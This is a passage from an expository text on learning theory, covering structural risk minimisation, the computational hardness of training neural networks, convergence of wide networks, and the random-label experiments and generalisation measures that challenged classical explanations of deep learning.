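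| Linear | falls like 1/n | thresholds at any real number |
| Arbitrarily slow | no general rate | all rules on the real line |

A game with an opponent separates the exponential classes from the rest. The opponent names one input after another, and whichever label each input gets, at least one rule must agree with all the labels so far. With real-number thresholds, the game can go on forever, because there is always another number between the highest score that passed and the lowest that was blocked. With thresholds at 1, 2, 3 and so on, the first blocked message leaves only finitely many thresholds, and the game must then end. If the opponent can play forever, exponential speed is impossible. Learning can be arbitrarily slow when the opponent can play forever in a harder version, naming one input, then two at once, then three and so on, with every combination of labels still possible each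 time.

The VC dimension does not determine these speeds. Suppose messages fall into separate groups of one, two, three and so on, and each rule blocks some members of a single group and nothing else. The VC dimension is infinite because the groups grow without limit, so the class has no PAC guarantee. Yet the first blocked message identifies the group and leaves only finitely many possible rules, and the error then falls exponentially. The number of examples needed depends on the distribution, and no single sample size is enough for every distribution.

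This helps to reconcile the theory with experiments from the early 1990s, cited by Bousquet and colleagues, in which error fell much faster than PAC bounds suggested. A PAC bound gives the worst error over all distributions at each sample size, while an experimenter measures how error falls for one distribution. The faster rates are less useful as guarantees because their constants depend on the distribution, which the user does not know. The rates also depend on the learning method. For some classes that allow exponential learning, certain ways of picking a rule with zero training error are arbitrarily slow.

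### Structural risk minimisation

*Structural risk minimisation*, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s, lets the data influence the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error. The designer first sets out a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, each with a finite VC dimension and usually each containing the one before. Each class also gets a weight w, and the weights add up to at most 1. The method then picks the hypothesis with the lowest value of

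training error + C · √( (d + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m ),

where C is a constant, and d and w belong to the class that contains the hypothesis. If several classes contain it, the one with the smallest penalty counts.

Suppose the best filter using single words has a training error of 6% and a penalty of 2%. The figures are 2% and 4% for pairs of words, and 0% and 9% for groups of three. The totals are 8%, 6% and 9%, so the method selects the filter using pairs, even though the filter using groups of three makes no errors on the training data.

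The penalty makes it possible to treat all the classes at once. Each class gets a share wδ of the allowed chance of failure, and the shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in every class has a true error no higher than its total. *Nonuniform Learning* (Sutherland, 2024) shows that the method can finish even if the sequence of classes is infinite. The method finds the hypothesis with the lowest training error in each class in turn, and stops when the penalties of all later classes exceed the best total so far. This assumes that the computer can do each search exactly.

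Not knowing the right class in advance adds little to the error bound. Sutherland calculates that if the best rule is in class number k, the extra term is at most √(ln k / m), where m is the number of examples, errors are between 0 and 1, and the class weights are proportional to 1/k². For the hundredth class and 10,000 examples, that is about two percentage points.

The method cannot give a sample size in advance, because the number of examples needed to come within ε of a particular hypothesis depends on where that hypothesis lies in the sequence, though not on the distribution. This guarantee is weaker than PAC and stronger than universal consistency. Sutherland proves that, for two labels, any class with such a guarantee is a sequence of classes that each have finite VC dimension. The proof groups the hypotheses by the number of examples needed to get within 1/8 of them with probability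 6/7, then uses the no-free-lunch theorem to show that every group has finite VC dimension. Sterkenburg notes that no such sequence contains every rule if there are infinitely many possible inputs. In that case, a method that covers every rule has no guarantee of this kind.

The designer must fix the sequence and the weights before seeing the data. Otherwise the designer could add a class containing only a rule that happens to fit the sample perfectly, and give it almost no penalty. The same condition applies when the weights reflect the length of the shortest program for each rule, as in Solomonoff's mixture. Sutherland compares this to contests for the shortest computer program, which by default ban languages written after the contest began.

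The philosopher John Norton argues that a preference for simplicity only stands in for background facts about the subject. On that view, the method's penalty helps if the truth happens to lie early in the sequence and does harm if it doesn't. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory cannot show that the truth is simple, or that one sequence is better than another. The simplicity in question is also a property of classes, not of individual rules. He defends the penalty as a good strategy even for someone who assumes nothing about where the truth lies.

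His argument compares the possible gains from structural risk minimisation with the possible losses. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights and δ = 0.05. If the best rule is in class 25, structural risk minimisation gives an error bound about 44% lower than empirical risk minimisation over the largest class. If the best rule is only in class 100, the bound is about 2% higher. Structural risk minimisation gives the lower bound as long as the best rule is in one of the first 95 classes.

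This alone is of little help to someone whose best rule is in class 100, because the bound for the largest class may already have been too weak to use. Sterkenburg therefore adds that the user can learn from the outcome. If the method selects a rule from an early class, the penalty is small and the training error is a good indication of the true error, so a low training error is a reason to keep the rule and a high one is a reason to start again with a different sequence of classes. A rule from a late class suggests that the sequence suited the task badly. These inferences require penalties small enough to be informative, and they go beyond the guarantee, which covers only the method.

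In practice, penalties calculated from worst-case bounds are often too large, and Sutherland warns that the method then favours rules that are too simple. How well it works depends on how tight a bound the designer can prove. The usual alternative is to train several models from different classes and compare them on examples kept out of training. Engineers still commonly use a milder form of the penalty, adding a term for the size of the weights to the training loss. Sutherland shows that structural risk minimisation leads to almost the same formula for linear models, except that engineers usually set the strength of the penalty by trial and error instead of deriving it from a theorem.

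## Why searching for the best model is hard, and what gradient descent does instead

The guarantees for empirical risk minimisation and structural risk minimisation assume that the computer finds the hypothesis with the lowest training error in a class. It can do this for a short list of rules by trying them all, but a neural network can represent too many hypotheses to try. Theorems proved since the 1980s show that no efficient method works in every case unless some widely held beliefs about computation are false. Yet engineers routinely train large networks to near-zero training error.

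### What an incomplete search costs

With enough examples for uniform convergence to within ε, the hypothesis with the lowest training error has a true error at most 2ε above the lowest in the class. If the search stops at a hypothesis whose training error is ρ above the lowest, the limit rises by ρ:

true error of the result ≤ lowest true error in the class + 2ε + ρ.

If the best spam filter in the class errs on 0.5% of messages, ε is 1%, and the search returns a filter whose training error is 3 percentage points above the lowest in the class, the guarantee allows that filter an error of up to 5.5%.

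But ρ is usually unknown. A filter with a training error of 4% may be the best in its class, or another setting of the weights may make no mistakes, and the only way to find out is to solve the search problem. A training error of zero is the exception, because nothing can be lower. This check isn't available for language models, which predict the next word of a text, because the same opening words continue differently in different texts. Their lowest possible average loss is therefore an unknown number above zero.

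Part of the guarantee still holds after a bad search. Uniform convergence covers every hypothesis in the class, so the filter with a training error of 4% has a true error of at most 5%, whatever procedure found it. But the company can no longer be sure that the class contains nothing much better.

### Fitting three units

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) studies a very small network. It has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, two hidden units that read all the inputs, and one output unit that reads the two hidden units. Each unit compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Given a list of labelled examples, the task is to decide whether any setting of the weights and thresholds labels them all correctly.

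Blum and Rivest proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

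The proof translates a known NP-complete puzzle, set splitting, into training data. Suppose someone has to divide the words A, B and C into two groups so that neither the pair A and B nor the pair B and C ends up in the same group. The translation produces six messages for a spam filter:

- a message with none of the three words is wanted;
- a message with only A, only B or only C is spam;
- a message with A and B, or with B and C, is wanted.

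A solution to the puzzle gives a network that fits these messages. Here the solution puts B in one group and A and C in the other. The first hidden unit gives B a weight of 1 and the other words a weight of −3, and fires if the total exceeds 1/2. The second gives A and C a weight of 1 and B a weight of −3, with the same threshold. The output unit blocks a message if either hidden unit fires. Each single-word message makes one of them fire, so it is blocked. The two-word messages score −2 on both units, so neither fires and the messages get through.

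Conversely, a network of this form that fits the messages gives a solution to the puzzle. Each single-word message must make at least one hidden unit fire, and the word goes in that unit's group. If A and B were both in the first unit's group, each would have a weight above the unit's threshold. That threshold cannot be negative, because the unit does not fire on the message with no words. The sum of the two weights would therefore also exceed the threshold, and the filter would block the wanted message containing A and B. Six more examples with three more inputs rule out the other ways the output unit could combine the hidden units.

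The puzzle is easy to solve by hand with three words, but there are 2^99 ways to divide 100 words, or about 6 × 10^29. A quick method for fitting the network would find a valid division whenever one exists.

The difficulty carries over from fitting to learning. Given any m training examples, suppose the distribution draws each with probability 1/m. A hypothesis with a true error below 1/m on this distribution must get all m examples right. A polynomial-time PAC learner that always returned a three-unit network would therefore solve the fitting problem with high probability. Allowing some errors does not necessarily make the problem easier. Blum and Rivest cite a 1987 result by Stephen Judd that, for some larger and more irregular networks, the problem stays NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right.

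However, a larger model can make the search easier. Blum and Rivest also considered a three-unit network whose output unit fires when exactly one hidden unit does. Fitting this network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit can fit any data that the network can, provided it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, finds the single unit's weights in polynomial time. For 100 inputs, the single unit has about 5,000 weights and the original network about 200. The single unit's VC dimension is also about 5,000, so its guarantee requires far more examples.

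### Functions that are hard to learn in any form

A hardness result for one kind of network does not settle whether the task itself is hard, because the learner might succeed by switching to a larger class. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, first presented in 1989, Kearns and Valiant used cryptography to prove a hardness result that holds even when the learner may return any hypothesis that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time.

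In public-key encryption, Alice publishes a method for encoding messages and keeps the method for decoding them secret. The RSA system does this with prime numbers. As a toy example, Alice picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33. To encode a number, anyone can raise it to the third power and take the remainder after division by 33, so 4 becomes 31. Alice decodes 31 by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder again, which gives 4. She found the exponent 7 using the two primes. In real keys the product has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a quick way to find the decoding exponent from the product alone.

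An eavesdropper, Eve, can encode as many numbers as she likes. Each encoded number and its original, such as 31 and 4, form a labelled example of the decoding function. If a learning method could find that function from examples in polynomial time, Eve could use it to read Alice's mail. Kearns and Valiant refined this idea to cover quite simple classes of functions, including Boolean formulae and threshold circuits of constant depth, which they describe as a simplified form of neural network. A polynomial-time learner for any of these classes would break RSA, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing.

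Suppose a 10,000-bit program can do the decoding. By the finite-class formula, about 700,000 examples are enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that any program of that length that fits them all has a true error of at most 1%. Eve can get this modest number of examples, but she has no feasible way to find such a program.

The result assumes that RSA is secure and that two related problems in number theory are hard, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Kearns and Valiant also give a general method that works with other encryption systems of this type, so the argument could still hold if RSA were broken. One alternative is encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a new attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a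 group of cryptographers, explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and exploits special algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without that structure. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in Constantin's *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (2026), says the work does not concern RSA.

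### ReLU networks and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Blum and Rivest proved their hardness result for units whose output jumps at a threshold, and left open whether it extends to units with smooth outputs. That depends on the unit: fitting is trivial for some specially designed smooth functions, but theorists in the 1990s proved that it is NP-complete for a three-unit network with piecewise-linear units. In 2018, Pasin Manurangsi and Daniel Reichman proved that minimising the squared error of even a single ReLU is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

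If the weights can be any real numbers, the problem is probably harder still. Abrahamsen and colleagues proved in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that finding weights with a total error below a given limit is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most experts expect this class of problems, called ER, to be strictly larger than NP. If they are right, some training problems have solutions that can't be written in a form a computer can check quickly. This extra difficulty disappears when a computer stores each weight in 16 bits, since it can then check any proposed setting directly, but the problem is still NP-hard.

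Some later theorems show how long training must take, under a stronger assumption. If a network has few inputs, an exhaustive search can fit a ReLU unit by trying every way a plane can divide the training points. For n points with d inputs, there are roughly n^d ways. With 10,000 points, that is about 10^8 for two inputs and 10^80 for twenty. In 2022, Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier proved that no method for two-layer ReLU networks can do essentially better, assuming the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*.

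The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem. It states that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that this is false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

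2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation.

The lower bound for ReLU networks is therefore unproven, but it could still be true, and Fortnow says the same of everything else derived from the hypothesis. We don't know whether a faster method for these networks exists. Froese and colleagues also proved a weaker result, that the exponent must grow with d in some way, under a different assumption that the refutation leaves open.

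| What is hard | Assumption behind the proof | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting three threshold units; minimising the squared error of one ReLU | P ≠ NP | Open, widely believed |
| Learning Boolean formulae or threshold circuits in any form | RSA or related problems are hard | No efficient method known on ordinary computers |
| Fitting two-layer ReLU networks much faster than by exhaustive search, when inputs are few | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Assumption false, lower bound unproved |

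About two years before the refutation, Gasarch argued that P ≠ NP had better support than two more specific conjectures about how fast a computer can solve particular problems. He published the argument only after the refutation, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), and calls it dated. At the time of the argument, many people had tried and failed to refute each of the three. He thought P ≠ NP had further support that the other two lacked, because a polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), written after the refutation, Fortnow still lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved.

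The new algorithm does not make training faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its best version is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. A faster method for 3-SAT also does not automatically speed up other problems in NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The obvious translation of a training problem also adds too many, because it needs variables for the arithmetic on every training example as well as for the weights.

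### Why large networks fit their training data anyway

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Blum and Rivest's theorem implies that any quick training method will fail on some training sets, such as those that encode difficult puzzles. It gives no reason to expect that sets of photographs or emails are among them, but nobody has a mathematical description of real data precise enough to prove that such sets are easy.

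The difficulty also depends on the size of the network. Blum and Rivest fixed the network at three units and let the number of examples grow. Engineers can instead add units until the data are easy to fit. An overparameterised network usually has many weight settings that fit every example exactly.

A model with two weights and one training example shows why this helps. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the example has inputs 1 and 2 and correct output 3. Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 3 fits it exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error moves straight towards this line from any starting point if the steps are small enough. From (0, 0) it arrives at (0.6, 1.2), and from (1, 0) it arrives at (1.4, 0.8). With three examples, the model would in general have no exact fit.

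The predictions of a neural network do not depend on its weights in this simple way, and gradient descent could in principle get stuck. In 2018 Simon Du and colleagues proved that it does not if the network is wide enough. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units. Training adjusts the hidden weights, which start at random values, and leaves the output weights fixed at 1 or −1. The output is the sum over all units divided by √m. The n training inputs all have length 1, and no two of them are equal or opposite. If

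m ≥ C · n^6 / (λ^4 δ^3),

where C is a constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, gradient descent with a small enough step size η multiplies the total squared training error by at most 1 − ηλ/2 at every step. The error therefore shrinks exponentially towards zero.

λ measures how easily the network can distinguish the training inputs. It is the smallest eigenvalue of an n-by-n table whose entry for two inputs at an angle θ, in radians, is cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π). For two inputs at right angles, λ is 0.5. If the two are nearly the same, with cos θ = 0.99, λ falls to about 0.027. The width the condition requires is proportional to 1/λ⁴, so it rises more than 100,000-fold.

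The proof works because no single unit has to change much. With a million units, each contributes a thousandth of its output to the total. If every unit's output moves by a thousandth in the helpful direction, the network's output changes by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1. The hidden weights therefore stay close to their random starting values, and nearly all the units remain switched on or off for the same inputs. As long as that holds, the network behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights, and gradient descent moves toward an exact fit as it does with two weights.

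Real networks do not meet this condition, because for 10,000 training messages n⁶ is 10²⁴, even before the other factors. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song soon extended the result to deep networks whose width is polynomial in the number of examples and layers. Later proofs require much less width. In 2021 Quynh Nguyen proved convergence for deep ReLU networks with only one wide layer. The width that layer needs grows like n, n² or n³, depending on how the weights are initialised.

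This approach has another limitation, which remains at smaller widths. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that theorems of this type may explain why very wide networks converge but not how networks learn features, the internal representations built up during training. If the weights barely move, the hidden units keep computing nearly the same random features they started with. In the 2026 theorem for dependent data, described earlier, the network also stays close to a linear approximation of itself. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, still write that neural networks optimise better than classical theory can guarantee. They favour theories that accurately predict average behaviour over ones that prove worst-case bounds.

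The missing theorem matters less for a particular network, because engineers can compute the training error and see whether the search has produced a good fit. They can't measure the true error directly.

### A good fit to the wrong rule

Du and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the labels except a limit on their size. If the company replaced its labels with coin tosses, a wide enough network would still reach a training error of zero, but it would mispredict about half of future tosses. The VC bounds cannot rule this out, because a class that can fit any labels on its n training inputs has a VC dimension of at least n. If engineers widen the network as the data grow so that it can always fit any labels, there are never as many examples as the guarantee requires.

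The same thing can happen when the labels follow an exact rule, as in Eve's problem. If she trained a very wide network on her encoded messages, gradient descent would fit all her examples. A network of moderate size could even represent Alice's decoding rule. Yet if RSA is secure, no network that Eve can train in polynomial time will decode new messages much better than guessing. This is compatible with the convergence theorem because that theorem is about training error and the cryptographic one is about true error.

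Most practical tasks are not codes, and trained networks usually predict well on them. But a network can have a low true error without following the intended rule. Suppose all the spam in the company's 10,000 messages came from senders outside its address book. A filter that recognises fraudulent offers and a filter that blocks every unknown sender could then both have a training error of zero. Gradient descent on these messages will return some rule that fits them, and no convergence theorem gives a reason to expect the one the company intended.

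## Experiments that undid the classical explanation of neural networks, from 2016

The VC guarantees don't cover a network that can fit any labels, yet such networks usually predict well. Around 2015, theorists hoped to explain this with a better measure of the size of a hypothesis class. Experiments published in 2016 ruled out a large group of such measures, and later work found serious faults in their replacements.

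### The search for the right measure of size

The VC dimension depends on every labelling that a network could produce with some setting of its weights, but training may reach only a small fraction of these labellings. If the networks that training produces form a small enough class, uniform convergence within that class would explain why they predict well. Theorists therefore looked for a measure of that class's size.

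In the 1990s Peter Bartlett proved an error bound for certain networks that depends on the size of the weights rather than their number. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues generalised it in 2015. That same year, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved a bound based on *stability*, meaning how little replacing one training example changes the trained network. In the essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, LawrenceC (2026) recalls "cautious optimism" in early 2016 that this work would lead to bounds that apply in practice.

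Engineers also deliberately limited their networks, a practice called *regularisation*. They used weight decay, the penalty on large weights mentioned earlier; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples, such as cropped photographs. Theory suggested that a network with more weights than examples would need some regularisation to predict well.

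### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They used smaller versions of two image networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two plain networks with one and three hidden layers. Each had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, or 24 to 35 per training photograph.

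They trained networks on five versions of the data:

- the original photographs and labels;
- the original photographs with random labels;
- photographs with their pixels rearranged, in the same way for every photograph;
- photographs with their pixels rearranged in a different random way each time;
- random noise in place of the photographs.

The networks fitted all five. Random labels are unrelated to the photographs, so no method can do better than guessing on new photographs, which gives an accuracy of 10%. The table shows the results without regularisation.

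| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Zhang and colleagues used the same training procedure for the random labels as for the true ones. Training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long with the random labels, according to LawrenceC's summary. The networks began to fit random pixels and noise sooner than random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because random images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do. Du and colleagues' convergence theorem is consistent with this explanation, since training is faster when the inputs are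 easier to distinguish.

A further experiment replaced only some of the labels with random ones. The networks still fitted every training example, but their error on the test photographs rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks were learning the pattern in the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

The results were similar on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, and 91.18% with dropout and weight decay. Its test accuracy was about 0.1%, the same as guessing.

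Regularisation helped on the true labels but wasn't what made the networks predict well. On CIFAR-10, cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy was 77.84% with all three methods and 59.80% with none, but 59.80% is still about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing. Regularised networks could also fit random labels, except for AlexNet with weight decay. But weight decay raised AlexNet's test accuracy on the true labels by only about one percentage point, so this restriction cannot be the main reason it predicts well.

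Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n different examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 photographs of 2,352 numbers each, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network they tested.

The construction reduces each example to a single number, sorts the examples by that number, and gives each one a hidden unit that switches on just below it. Suppose three examples have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, their units switch on at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and their labels are 1, 0 and 1. Only the first unit is on at the first example, where it outputs 0.5, so its output weight must be 2. At the second example the first unit contributes 3, so the second unit needs a weight of −6 to bring the total to 0. The third unit then needs a weight of 10. Each new unit corrects its own example without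 affecting the earlier ones, so the method works for any labels.

### Why a measure of the class cannot explain the difference

Suppose a theorist proves that the generalisation gap is very likely to be at most G, whatever the labels are. G may depend on the design of the network, the training procedure, the photographs and the number of examples, but not on the labels. Inception's gap with random labels was about 90 percentage points, so G must be at least about 90 points. Restoring the true labels reduces the gap to about 14 points but leaves G unchanged, so the bound only shows that the network does no worse than guessing. A cleverer proof would not help, because any smaller G would be wrong for random labels.

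This argument covers the VC dimension, which depends only on the class. It also covers *Rademacher complexity*, a measure that takes the training inputs into account. For n inputs and a class of rules that answer +1 or −1, it is the average, over random labels of +1 and −1, of

the highest value in the class of (1/n) · (sum over all inputs of random label × answer).

If the best rule matches 60% of the random labels, the Rademacher complexity is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If some rule always matches all of them, it is 1. The generalisation gap is at most about the Rademacher complexity, so a value of 1 gives a vacuous bound. Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes close to measuring this complexity directly, and it suggests a value near 1 for their networks.

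*Uniform stability*, the usual form of stability, fails for the same reason. It measures the largest effect that replacing one example can have, whatever the labels, so it has the same value for true and random labels. Weaker forms take the labels into account, but theorists have found them hard to use.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an updated version of the paper, describe their target as *effective capacity*, the size of the set of hypotheses that the training procedure can reach. Around 2015, researchers hoped this set would be small. In the experiments it was large enough to include networks that had memorised the whole training set.

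"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" also concludes that whatever makes networks easy to train cannot be what makes them predict well on new data, because training is nearly as easy on random labels as on true ones.

### Bounds that depend on the trained weights

A network that has learned true labels has different weights from one that has memorised random labels. A generalisation bound calculated from the trained weights can therefore differ between the two, even though both networks belong to the same hypothesis class.

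The three-unit construction shows why the size of the weights might matter. The output weights were 2, −6 and 10 for the labels 1, 0 and 1, but they would be 2, −4 and 4 for the labels 1, 1 and 1. Irregular labels need larger corrections, so large weights might be a sign of memorising.

In 2017 Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved a bound of this kind. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is

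true error ≤ (share of training examples with a margin of γ or less) + C · b · S · R / (γ√m).

The *margin* is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, and γ is a threshold on the margin. C is a constant, b is the length of the longest input, and m is the number of examples. S is the product of the layers' *spectral norms*. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. R measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values, relative to their size. Five layers with a spectral norm of 3 give S = 3⁵ = 243, and five with a spectral norm of 4 give S = 4⁵ = 1,024.

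The bound still relies on uniform convergence. The theorem covers all networks at once but gives a tighter bound for those with smaller weights and larger margins, much as in structural risk minimisation.

Zhang and colleagues had already found some evidence that small weights are an unreliable sign of low test error. They fitted a model that is linear in its weights to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Processing the images first raised the overall size of the weights from about 220 to 390 but lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

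Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how the new bounds change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST images, updating the weights after every image. They stopped each run when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training images, but the 2017 bound and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, using a hundred times as many images cuts the test error to about a seventh and makes the bounds at least about 23 times as large.

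The new bounds rise because the weights grow with the amount of training data. The product of the spectral norms increased roughly in proportion to m, the number of training examples, which more than cancelled the division by √m. The older VC bounds are also far too large for such networks, but they fall as m increases. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained with larger batches of images, the new bounds behaved better, so the rise depends partly on the training procedure.

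### A good classifier that fails on a mirrored data set

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which uniform convergence fails to explain generalization even when the class is shrunk further, to only the networks that training produces on the task in question.

In a simple version of their example, a spam filter receives one informative number and D random numbers for each message. The label y is 1 for spam and −1 for wanted mail. The informative number is 2y/√m. Each random number is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 32/D, independently of the label. The filter multiplies all the numbers by weights, adds them up, and blocks the message if the total is positive.

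All the weights start at zero. One step of training multiplies each message's numbers by its label y and adds the results to the weights. The weight on the informative number is then m × 2/√m = 2√m. The weights on the random numbers are the sum of the training messages' random parts, each multiplied by its message's label.

Suppose there are 1,000 training messages and 10 million random numbers per message. To see whether the filter is right, multiply its total by the correct label, so that a positive result means a correct answer:

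- On a new message, the informative part contributes 2√m × 2/√m = 4. The message's random numbers are unrelated to those in the training set, so their contribution is close to zero, typically about 0.3 in either direction. The result is about 4, and the filter is almost never wrong.
- On a training message, the informative part again contributes 4. The weights also contain a copy of the message's own random numbers, which adds the sum of their squares, about 32. The result is about 36.
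- On a mirrored copy of a training message, with the sign of every random number reversed, the copy in the weights counts against the right answer. The result is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the filter is wrong.

The filter therefore has a true error close to zero, yet it misclassifies every example in the mirrored training set. The mirrored set was exactly as likely to be the training set as the real one was, because reversing the signs of the random numbers does not change their distribution.

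Uniform convergence requires every filter in the class to have an error on the sample close to its true error, for all samples except a fraction δ, and the exceptions must be the same for every filter. A filter trained on one set of a mirrored pair is wrong on all of the other set. For a bound much below 100% to hold, the exceptions would therefore have to include at least one set from nearly every pair, which is about half of all possible samples. If δ is at most a quarter, some pair contains no exceptions, so no uniform convergence bound can be much below 100%. This is true even if the class contains only filters that training produces and that have a true error close to zero.

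The example has some artificial features, such as a signal that weakens as the number of training points, m, grows, but Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an ordinary ReLU network. The network was trained to identify which of two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.1, a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on. As m rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m. They then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points. The boundary it had learned was in about the right place on average but bulged around each training point.

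Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that training typically produces decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale and irregular on a small one. The irregularities hardly affect the true error because new inputs rarely land on them. But someone who knew the training set could list tens of thousands of inputs that the accurate network in their experiment gets wrong.

### Testing the measures against trained networks

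A measure that gives a vacuous bound could still be useful if it correctly ranked networks by their generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 measures for this ability in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven features of the network and its training, such as depth, width and step size, with three choices for each. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, and repeated runs and a second image dataset brought the total to over 10,000. They stopped training at nearly the same training loss each time, so that a measure could not predict the gap merely by tracking differences in that loss.

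The score is 1 if a measure ranks every pair of networks correctly, −1 if it ranks every pair incorrectly, and around 0 if it does no better than chance.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Path norm | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 |
| The true gap with a little random noise added | 0.71 |

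A score of −0.54 means the spectral measure put about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. The VC dimension also has a negative score because deeper and wider networks tended to have smaller gaps. The *path norm* combines the products of the weights along every route from an input to an output. *Sharpness* is how easily a small change to the weights spoils the fit to the training data, and measures based on it did best overall.

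An average score can hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study of 24 measures, found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

Even the better measures can depend on details that hardly affect predictions. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained a standard image network on pictures of clothing with two versions of gradient descent. The test error barely changed, but the path norm varied widely. With one version, it started at around 100,000 and fell as the amount of data grew. With the other, at the same step size, it was around 0.1 and had no consistent trend. Reducing the second version's step size brought the path norm back above 100,000.

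In many modern networks, each layer rescales its results, so multiplying the weights by a constant has no effect on the output. Zhang and Louis prove that changing the training schedule of such a network can make its weights grow enormously while its predictions at every step stay the same as under the original schedule. A measure based on the raw size of the weights then grows without any change in the network's behaviour.

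Some measures have the opposite fault. One based on sharpness was much less sensitive to the training procedure, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the networks' errors on the three clearly differed. Zhang and Louis also examined a recent bound that applies to a compressed copy of a network. Most of the bound came from the copy's own training error, while the complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data.

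Zhang and Louis accept the objection that a good measure should depend on the training procedure, since different procedures can select different hypotheses, but they point out that the measures changed drastically even when the test error did not. They had better results with a bound based on how likely random weights are to fit the training data. It ranked the three collections correctly, but by design it cannot reflect any effect of the training procedure.

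### What the training data cannot reveal

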